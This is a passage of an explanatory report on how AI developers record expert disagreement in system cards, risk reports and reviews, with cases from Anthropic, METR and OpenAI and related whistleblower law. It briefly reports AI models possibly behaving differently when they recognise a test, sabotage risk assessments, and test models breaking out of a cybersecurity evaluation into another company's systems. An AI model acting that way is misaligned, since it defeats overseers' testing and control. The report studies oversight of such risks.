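Of these groups, the insurers are most like regulators or boards, since they are used to expert advice and to deciding without certainty. Their results suggest that professional readers can use two conflicting estimates about as well as a range, but may doubt the experts' competence where they expected agreement. Both findings probably apply to regulators and boards.

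The insurers' prices are a less reliable guide to how a board would respond. An insurer can charge a little more when uncertainty rises a little, but a board facing a threshold decision has to choose yes or no. A board under commercial pressure also has a reason to prefer the eight reviewers who say 5%. The insurers had no launch date to protect, so the experiments can't show how strong that temptation would be.

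Martin Baekgaard and colleagues ran survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians for "The Role of Evidence in Politics" (2019). The politicians' existing attitudes biased how they interpreted factual information, and more evidence strengthened the bias. This fits Gustafson and Rice's finding that prior beliefs often shape how readers respond to uncertainty. If officials misread evidence that points one way, a document with two expert opinions makes it even easier for them to choose the one that fits their existing attitudes.

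Other readers lean towards caution. In "Alarmist decisions with divergent risk information" (1997), W. Kip Viscusi found that people gave disproportionate weight to the higher of two risk estimates. A regulator might do the same, since the public will blame it for a disaster more readily than for a delayed product. A regulator and a company could therefore read the same conflicting estimates and each move further towards the answer it already preferred. As a precaution, the board can decide, before it sees the estimates, how high a probability would justify the safeguard.

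The experiments on public trust apply least to readers of risk assessments, because people who read a 50-word news story can't question either scientist, while a regulator can call Rao and ask to see the trial. Koehler's result is harder to dismiss. His participants made their mistake even though they already had the correct count, and a board member who skims a report before a meeting could easily do the same.

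### Formats the evidence favours

For the ten reviewers, these findings favour a passage like this one:

> Few laboratory trials exist on this question, and experts often disagree about it. Eight of the ten reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the model has reached the level, and two (Rao and Lindholm) think there is a 60% chance. All ten accept the written test scores. The eight think amateurs fail because they lack hands-on practice, which the model can't supply, while Rao and Lindholm think amateurs fail because nobody corrects their mistakes, and that the model can correct them. Rao and Lindholm both base their view on the same trial, which the other eight did not see. A second trial could show which group is right.

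Some parts of this layout have more support than others. Koehler's experiments support putting the count first and avoiding two opposing statements, though he didn't test this exact layout. The work on numerical ranges supports giving percentages instead of "most" and "some", and the consensus experiments support telling readers that the two rely on one trial. The layout's opening sentence is a guess based on how the insurers reacted to hurricanes.

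The case for printing the reasons for a disagreement depends less on these experiments, because brief explanations of why two studies conflicted didn't seem to help the public. The board needs the reasons to choose a safeguard, and it can't order the second trial without knowing what the trial would settle.

Before relying on the passage, a developer could run a simple test. The developer could give half of a group of managers this version and the other half a version with two signed statements, then ask everyone how many reviewers dissented, why, and what the company should do next.

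## What AI developers' risk documents record today

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish two main kinds of risk document. A system card, which OpenAI sometimes calls a model card, accompanies a new model and reports the model's test results. A risk report covers all of a company's important models and gives the company's argument that their risk is low enough for it to continue. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both included some disagreement in these documents, mostly by surveying staff or asking outsiders to check their work.

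### The staff survey behind Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, which is roughly the ability to do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Automated tests could no longer settle this because recent models had reached the top of most of them, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on an earlier survey of this kind.

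The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%, and 11 of the 16 participants chose it.

Anthropic then contacted the five participants. Its *System Card* for Opus 4.6 (2026) disclosed that they had first answered differently, and explained that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic's Risk Report, dated the same month, did not mention the five and stated, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

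That sentence was wrong about one person. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, learned this from Anthropic while reviewing the report. Anthropic said this person had clearly been answering something different. That may well be true, but it means Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

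An accurate version would hardly have been longer: "Eleven of the 16 thought this unlikely. After we asked the other five what they had meant, four agreed and one gave no direct answer." Readers would then know that almost a third of the group had not agreed at first, and might ask why so many people had understood the question differently. As with the ten reviewers and "substantial help", some of this disagreement was probably about definitions. It makes sense to clarify what people mean in such cases, as long as the first count stays in the document.

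Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, which can shift a count even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose four of the 16 think the model is close to the threshold, but two of them misread the question and tick "unlikely". Two colleagues who consider the model harmless misread it the other way, so the first count is still four. If the company then talks only to the four people it counted, it corrects two mistakes, misses the other two, and ends up with a count of two. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up with everyone, or with a random few from each side, would avoid the problem.

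METR was more worried about the 50% cut-off. Anthropic could have published the same sentence if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, which few readers would find reassuring. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people write any percentage. Individual percentages would also show how much the staff disagreed.

The wording may also have influenced respondents. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, its first line stated that the answers would help rule that level in or out, and the table with the key question described capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered these issues and the small sample minor. But the sample size does limit what a unanimous result could show. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model was close to the threshold, a random group of 16 would include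 none of them about 19% of the time.

METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Staff who made the same mistake would overrate a model, so this doubt isn't in itself a reason to think the survey understated the risk.

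In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi also criticized the method. He was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead based on a staff survey after its usual ways of ruling out the capability had stopped working. He still thought the company was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, and he considered other developers' systems worse.

### Reviewers who accept the conclusion and reject the argument

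METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had been given only that evidence.

METR's conclusion also depended on its own tests of the model and on the fact that, by the time it finished its review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use didn't exist when Anthropic made its threshold decision. The review should therefore give a board some reassurance about Opus 4.6 but much less about the method, since Anthropic would have to decide on the next model before the public had used it.

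In its review, METR graded separately, for each main claim, whether the report explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself believed the claim. It agreed with four of the five claims it graded and was uncertain about the fifth, which was that the risk is low as long as no model can fully automate research. METR pointed out that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction of the work. A larger staff survey would not have settled this disagreement, because it is about causes.

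METR reserved the label "critical" for problems serious enough to make it reject a key conclusion, and gave it to none. But it also wrote that without evidence from outside the report, it would have requested much more information, and would have called some problems critical if Anthropic hadn't supplied enough. A reader who only scanned the grades could miss how much the verdict depended on that evidence.

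METR (2026) published two versions of the review in May. The original criticises the Risk Report as METR received it, including the miscounted survey answer. The updated version drops that criticism because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text, and an appendix lists what changed. METR recommends reading the original. Publishing both versions is better than quietly fixing the mistake, because readers can see what the disagreement was and how the two organisations settled it. METR's appendix is also much quicker to use than the IPCC's files of review comments.

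METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished both versions on 27 April. Anthropic could ask METR to remove sensitive details, and METR could have indicated any redactions, but there were none. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR was free throughout to say that it was working on one, so outsiders might have noticed if nothing appeared. METR wants to end the veto in future reviews. While the veto remains, readers have to consider that a harsher review might not have been published.

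METR had already reviewed a narrower report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers (METR, 2026, published that March). It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but would have been less confident if the model had not already been public. It also found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. One concern was that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. METR also mentioned some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

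The fullest record of disagreement comes from a trial run the year before. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of this kind. They published it with two reviews, one by METR and one written and signed by two Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Bowman and his co-authors did not endorse every concern in the reviews, noted some of the disagreements in an appendix, and chose not to wait until everyone agreed.

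A signed internal review is very close to what Rao and Lindholm would write, since readers learn who in the company examined the case and what worried them. METR (2025), the outside review, also identified its main disagreement with the pilot report, over something the evaluations might have missed. METR added that this slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion but did not change its mind. This helps readers who lack the expertise to judge the dispute, because they can see how much it mattered to an expert reviewer.

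However, no release decision depended on the pilot. Anthropic (2025) stated that the model it assessed, Claude Opus 4, had not crossed the research threshold, so the company's rules didn't yet require such a case. Employees may find it easier to criticise a practice document than one that is delaying a launch. We would learn more if a company repeated the arrangement for a model its rules might stop it from releasing.

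The August 2026 Risk Report received less outside scrutiny. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, could request an external review of the report but had not done so. The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's model. Thezvi reports that Claude raised a concern, which he shared, about relying on alignment tests when a developer knows in advance what it will measure. The model's criticism is still worth reading, but it is not independent, because Anthropic trained Claude and the report assesses Claude models.

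SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the same report on automated research: "we are less confident in this assessment". This is candid, but like the IPCC's "low confidence", it doesn't show whether anyone disagreed.

Objections can also be hard to find when system cards build on one another. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic bases its assessment partly on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, an earlier model that the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This is an efficient way to assess a smaller release. But if somebody had objected to the assessment of Fable 5, the objection would be relevant to Opus 5 too, and a reader might have to search the earlier documents to find it. A short list of earlier objections that still apply would spare readers that search.

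### The recommendations OpenAI turned down

OpenAI used another format in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so the developer can't take it back or count on its safeguards to stay in place. OpenAI therefore trained the larger model to be harmful, to estimate what an attacker could do with it, and asked METR and other outside experts to review its plan for this test.

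In an appendix to the model card, OpenAI covered the recommendations it had implemented in one section and those it had not adopted in another. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations and explained to METR why it had turned down the others. Several of the recommendations concerned a single biology test. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four such tests, so METR expected the remaining one to strongly affect whether OpenAI would classify a model as high-risk.

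Recording what reviewers specifically asked for and whether the company did it is a practical way to record a disagreement, because nobody has to summarise a complicated argument fairly. OpenAI also received its reviewers' recommendations in time to act on them before release, whereas METR's review of the Risk Report came out after Opus 4.6 had been on sale for three months.

The number of adopted recommendations means little by itself. A company could accept nine small changes to its charts and refuse the one experiment that might have delayed the launch. Readers would have a much better idea of what the company had refused if reviewers were asked to mark in advance which recommendations could change the conclusion.

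A list of recommendations also may not show what the reviewers thought of the result. A reviewer could make 17 suggestions and be happy with the final decision, or see every suggestion adopted and still think the company should not release the model. Under its rules, Anthropic asks external reviewers directly whether they disagree with any key claim. OpenAI could have fixed this problem by asking its reviewers the same question at the end and printing their answers after the list.

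The table sets out what each document shows about the disagreement itself.

| Document | Disagreement disclosed? | Who held it? | Reasons given | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report by Bowman and colleagues, October 2025 | Yes | Two named employees and METR | Set out in the two reviews | Some points left open |
| Claude Opus 4.6 system card by Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes | Five unnamed employees of the 16 surveyed | Summarised in a sentence | Anthropic followed up with the five |
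| Survey result in the Risk Report by Anthropic, February 2026 | No | Not stated | Not stated | METR challenged the count and expected a correction |
| gpt-oss model card by OpenAI, August 2025 | Yes, as recommendations not adopted | Outside reviewers | OpenAI explained its refusals to METR | OpenAI decided |

The two rows from February 2026 describe the same 16 people. Someone who read only the Risk Report, the document that draws the conclusion about overall risk, would have believed that nobody had ever held the opposing view. Anthropic could have avoided this by copying one sentence from the system card. The public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate had a similar fault.

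### Who can overrule whom

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), the company's experts draft a Risk Report and ask colleagues to look for gaps and weak methods. The report and the colleagues' comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. These two make the final decision on whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. Once they have approved the report, they send it to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal comments.

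If Rao and Lindholm worked there and had put their objection in writing as internal feedback, the chief executive could overrule them but would have to pass on their comments, which the Board would normally see only after the decision. But the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would create much of the risk anyway.

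The public has no such right to see the comments. The policy requires a Risk Report to cover topics including threat models, test results, safeguards and the reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic must disclose when it has removed something from the public version, but it doesn't have to disclose that an employee disagreed. It must also share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, which makes it harder to publish a conclusion that most of the company's experts would consider false. Those employees can raise concerns if they think the redactions leave outsiders unable to judge the report.

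The written policy gives outside reviewers stronger rights. A formal reviewer must state whether they disagree with any of the report's key claims and give reasons, and may publish anything except confidential information. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there, and the Trust must approve the choice. The policy doesn't give Anthropic the kind of veto it held over METR's pilot review.

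These rights matter only when a review takes place. At a minimum, Anthropic commits to one when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that an outsider couldn't assess its conclusion. To qualify as highly capable, a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must be dramatically accelerating AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. For models below it, a review depends on Anthropic's willingness or a request from the Trust. Even a formal review can arrive after the Board and the Trust have considered the report, because reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing reviews before then.

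Whoever defines the threshold can also settle a disagreement. Anthropic revised its research threshold in July 2026 after further issues had come up in discussion. One was how to treat a case where AI tools made research much faster than it would otherwise be, but something else kept overall progress steady or slowing. The company decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the same trend might simply continue. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been hard to define. The changelog records the question, the answer and the reason, but not who raised the question or whether anyone still disagrees.

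When a developer publishes a change to a risk threshold, critics can dispute the change. thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer would modify the threshold or find some other way around it. He thinks the bar for such changes should be much higher, especially when a decision is pending. If two employees believed a model met the old definition, a new one could remove the basis for their objection without anyone answering it. A developer could guard against this by recording how its latest models would have fared under both versions.

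OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, separates advice from decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several parts of the company (OpenAI, 2025), recommends which safeguards a model needs. It can also recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee of the company's board oversees leadership's decisions, including major releases (OpenAI, 2025).

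Suppose the Safety Advisory Group concludes that a model needs stronger safeguards and the leadership disagrees. This disagreement would be easier to record than most because both sides can state their view as a concrete choice. For a similar disagreement about testing, the model's system card could include one line: "The Safety Advisory Group recommended a further test, and the leadership decided against it because the existing tests were sufficient." The group might also have been divided, and a single recommendation would not show that.

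The group's leadership rotates in one-year terms, according to a spokesperson in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. This makes written reasons more important, because a new chair who inherits only a list of approved launches can't tell which of them the previous members had doubts about.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches an early-warning threshold for a dangerous capability triggers a response plan, which corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve. Outsiders can tell from a council's approval who was responsible, but not whether the vote was unanimous or narrow.

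### What the law asks developers to document

The European Union's rules come closest to requiring a record of outside disagreement. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. In the report, the developer must justify its claim that the remaining risks are acceptable and identify conditions that would undermine that justification. It must also describe how it decided to proceed, including whether input from outsiders, including independent evaluators, informed the decision.

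The developer must also include any available reports from its independent evaluators. Signatories must use such evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. If an evaluator accepts the conclusion but not the argument, as METR did, the regulator could therefore read this in the evaluator's own words. The public might see less, because the code only requires developers to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

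The code is weaker on dissent from employees. It treats a workplace where staff can challenge decisions about risk as a sign of a healthy culture, and mentions anonymous surveys as one way to check. But a developer can meet that standard without telling the AI Office that two of its ten reviewers thought a particular model was too dangerous to release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could comply by stating that METR had reviewed its report, without adding that METR found the evidence inadequate. The law doesn't require an independent audit, although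 an earlier draft of the bill did. It also doesn't require developers to record internal objections, though it protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

After amendments negotiated with the governor, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach. It also centres on published frameworks and reports about new models, so a company can comply by reporting a single institutional view.

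The California law could still affect how companies describe agreement among their experts, because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that leaves out a minority view may not have misled anyone, but one that claims its experts were unanimous when it knows they weren't would have more trouble relying on that exception, especially if the objectors had put their views in writing.

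## What AI developers would gain or risk by publishing dissent

A developer can avoid falsely claiming unanimity by saying nothing about how its experts divided, so it will publish their objections only if it expects some benefit. Most of the evidence for such a benefit comes from other institutions. The obvious precedent, National Intelligence Estimates, fits an AI company badly. Intelligence agencies are separate bodies with their own directors, so Air Force analysts can contradict the CIA without contradicting their employer. They also write for officials with security clearances. Rao and Lindholm work for the company whose launch they want to hold back, and rivals and journalists might read their objections.

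### Where objections go now

If staff can't record a concern in their company's documents, they may raise it elsewhere. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter warning of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

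Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, so this was hardly a revolt against company leadership. The signatories were concerned about the speed of the whole field and didn't reject a judgement in any particular assessment, so it wasn't strictly dissent either. Someone could think that every model released so far was safe enough and still think the companies were moving too fast. A system card for one model has little room to discuss that concern.

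The letter's website records disagreement quite well, because signatories could add comments under their own names alongside the agreed text. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Readers still can't learn whether anyone who signed had objected to a threshold decision, or how many colleagues had declined to sign.

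Other people resign, as Jan Leike did in May 2024. He had co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control much more capable AI systems, and he wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. People can give up a lot by resigning, which is a reason to take their dissent seriously. But Leike's criticism was about priorities, and an outsider couldn't use it to check a particular test result. The company also loses the person most likely to object next time.

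When Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, left the company in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). A colleague who shared his worries but had a mortgage might have signed. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

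### What a developer and its readers could gain

If a developer publishes a dissent with a probability, rather than just "some members disagree", readers can later check who was right. Suppose the eight reviewers put the probability that the model has reached the level at 5%, Rao and Lindholm put it at 60%, and a later trial settles the question. If the model had reached the level, the dissenters gave that result 12 times the probability the majority did (60 ÷ 5). If it hadn't, the majority's probability for the result was about 2.4 times the dissenters' (95 ÷ 40). The majority would therefore have to be right in about three separate disputes like this one to make up for one correct warning, since 2.4 × 2.4 × 2.4 is about 14.

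No AI developer appears to have published such a record, so the argument rests on cases such as the 1961 dispute over Soviet missile launchers, which satellite photographs settled. An AI model's capability level can't be observed that directly, and a developer may change the threshold or add a safeguard before anyone finds out who was right. However, evidence can arrive quickly, as it did from the first few months of public use of Claude Opus 4.6. A company could keep the record private and learn from it, but it would have little reason to publish it if its dissenters usually turned out to be right.

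Publishing dissent would also stop leaders from overruling a warning that nobody else has seen. Anthropic's rules already send internal comments to the board. NASA's formal dissents also reach its Administrator, a public official responsible for the lives of a crew. But an AI company's chief executive answers to directors and investors, who may want to launch a model just as much as the chief executive does. Showing them the objection is worthwhile, but an outside reader adds more protection when everyone inside has the same incentive.

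A regulator could learn from dissent which test to ask for. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's consultation with METR on its open-weight models. That case differs from employee dissent because METR's staff were outsiders whose task was to find gaps, while employees would have to volunteer their objections. But employees may know about a failed experiment that outsiders don't. Because the regulator could receive dissents in confidence, this benefit is a stronger reason to record them and share them with someone than to publish them.

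Publishing objections may not make a conclusion more credible. In the reader experiments, disagreement never increased trust. Expert readers may react differently, particularly if a good answer appears beside each objection. They will also want to know how the company chose which objections to publish.

Suppose reviewers dissent from half of a company's threshold decisions, and the company publishes half of those dissents. Out of 100 decisions, 25 have a published dissent, 25 have a hidden one and 50 have none. If a report contains no dissent, there is a one-in-three chance that someone objected. If the company had promised to publish every dissent and kept its promise, a report without one would mean that nobody objected. A developer therefore gains the most credibility from a publication rule it adopts before it knows who will object. Anthropic's current policy contains no such rule.

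### What publication could cost

People may speak less freely if they expect the public to read what they say. A reviewer who thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has reached the level might write 5% to stay out of a published entry. A manager might also press harder for agreement, as agency representatives once worked to avoid a footnote.

No study seems to have tested the effects of publishing dissent at an AI company, and the available evidence is mixed. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", but all the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Many more people signed the 2026 letter by name, when their chief executives or chief scientists were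 signing too.

The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments, and experts still send them, but these experts don't work for the IPCC and can't lose a promotion there for dissenting. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report included a review signed by two employees, which at least shows that staff will sign criticism when no launch depends on it. A company could reduce the pressure to withhold dissent by collecting each reviewer's probability estimate privately before the discussion and publishing only the spread.

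### Punishment and identification

There are cases from AI companies, but they are hard to interpret. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove a dismissal like this was retaliation, and argue that this in itself is a warning to the employees who remain. Their article argues for stronger whistleblower laws, and one of the three, Karl Koch, runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. Still, whatever the truth about this case, an employee deciding whether to sign a dissent would be unsure whether she was dismissed for objecting.

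Companies also differ. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI developers on safety, noted that Anthropic had publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. The institute knew of no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic between its summer 2025 index and November 2025. The lack of reports could mean that Anthropic treats its critics well or that anyone it punished kept quiet, and a few months is a short period to judge by.

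Removing names from a dissent doesn't fully protect the dissenters. Rao and Lindholm are the only two reviewers who watched the amateurs' trial, so their colleagues would recognise them from their reasons. The company could try to protect them by leaving out those reasons, but a regulator needs them. Naming only the team protects a dissenter more if the team has 20 people than if it has three.

### Lawsuits, quotations and attackers

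A company's lawyers may worry that if someone later uses the model to make a pathogen, a victim's family could show a jury that two of the ten reviewers had warned the company. The fear is reasonable, but it is based on liability cases from other industries.

An unpublished dissent could still end up in court. In American civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other, so the legal risk comes mostly from writing the objection down. Congress can demand documents too. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations that include AI companies. A dissent that came out through a subpoena would appear without the company's answer, and would probably look worse than one the company published itself.

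The tobacco companies' internal papers were damaging partly because they contradicted what the companies had told the public. A published dissent can't do that. The comparison is imperfect because those papers showed what the companies knew, whereas Rao and Lindholm may be wrong. A written reply could help a developer show that it had considered their warning and had reasonable grounds for going ahead. Companies might instead tell staff to send every objection to the legal department, hoping that legal privilege would cover it, and the other reviewers might then never see it.

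Critics and competitors could also quote a dissent selectively. The reaction to the employees' letter shows how easily this can happen. The signatories asked for tools that could slow AI research if that became necessary, but CNN's report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), described them as urging the government to slow development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, complained that opponents' first move was to ignore the distinction between these two requests. He thought the letter had been worded carefully to preserve that distinction so that people with different views could sign.

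If readers can oversimplify a three-paragraph letter, they can do the same to a technical entry about a biology test. "Company's own experts say model is dangerous" would be a predictable headline for the ten reviewers' split. A developer can make this harder, though not impossible, by putting the count, both probabilities and the majority's reply in one short passage. A rival's sales team will still have no interest in the context. But if a company publishes nothing, its critics are left to guess, and former employees may give a less balanced account.

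Some details in a published dissent could help an attacker. To explain why they disagree, Rao and Lindholm might have to describe the laboratory step at which amateurs usually fail and how the chatbot gets them past it. This is a strong reason to withhold part of a dissent about biology or cyberattacks, but a weaker one when the dissent is about whether AI can do research. METR's review on that subject needed no redactions.

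The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer remove details from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could handle dissents the same way, though it could also falsely cite public safety to hide an embarrassing one. An auditor who compares the published and full versions could catch that.

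### Dissents for show, and delay

A company that wants credit for openness could publish only mild objections. Printing "One reviewer would have preferred a larger sample" does the company no harm and suggests that nobody had a more serious complaint. Proven cases at AI companies are hard to find, but the temptation is obvious. It would help if each dissenter gave a probability, which shows how far they are from the majority, and confirmed that the published version of their objection is fair.

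Companies may also fear that dissents will delay releases. METR's review of the Risk Report did not delay the release of Opus 4.6, because the model was already on sale. An employee who already knows the case could write a one-page objection in a day. Running a new test would take longer, but waiting may be the right choice if the result could change the decision. The company can also release the model with a temporary safeguard while the test runs.

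A developer shouldn't wait until everyone agrees, which Bowman and his colleagues also decided against. A right to dissent could even speed up a release. If eight of ten experts agree, they could write their conclusion without bargaining over each word with the other two. Delay is a greater risk when an objector can block the launch until they are satisfied with the answer. Neither NASA nor the intelligence agencies give dissenters that power.

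### What the law protects

SB 53 forbids the developers of the largest models to punish a "covered employee" for reporting a danger. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to address the problem. If they show in court that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

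Rao would probably count as a covered employee, since assessing risk is her job. She might not if she were a contractor. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the definition of a covered employee ambiguous and the threshold for harm unusually high. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

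A court might also ask whether her dissent reports a danger. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the model gives amateurs substantial help, which is a judgement about what the model can do. If she gives her manager the dissent and explains how people could die, the law may well protect her, but the section doesn't cover the same objection if she posts it online. The state's fine for retaliation is small, at most $10,000 per violation, although she could also sue for damages.

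The law helps more directly if a company misrepresents its experts' views. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that any employee, covered or not, is protected when telling the authorities that a developer has made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If the company claimed that all ten reviewers agreed, any employee who knew that Rao and Lindholm had dissented could report the claim.

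CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a reporting tool that the EU's AI Office has opened for people who work with AI providers. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower law has explicitly protected people who report violations of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch explain that the law covers contractors, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, and in certain situations people who go public. It is broader than California's law in those respects. But it protects reports of violations, and reviewers may disagree with a developer's decision that breaks no rules.

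Federal protection is still a proposal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law and the expected harm falls short of California's threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's test models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that this might happen. Under current law, it is unclear whether that employee could safely have told the government.

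Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass his original bill by unanimous consent in late September and that the bill was still pending in November.

A House proposal could also change the state rules. The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026, included whistleblower protections and independent audits, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Its sponsors then split it up, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act. This act would require developers to report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. One sponsor's office said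 it would also put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Whether employees in California would gain or lose protection would depend on the final wording.

### Three places to keep a dissent

An internal log would be the easiest design to adopt. California already requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for reports of serious danger. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and its responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. A log of threshold dissents could use much of the same process, but it would have to accept ordinary differences of judgement. Directors would also need to see each entry before the decision, because with quarterly reporting a developer could release a model in January and not show the board an objection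 to it until March.

A second design would open the log to an auditor or regulator. SB 53 comes close to this too, since large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request, and a developer could attach any dissents to them. Someone who read several companies' logs could also notice patterns that no single company would see, such as reviewers at three developers distrusting the same biology test.

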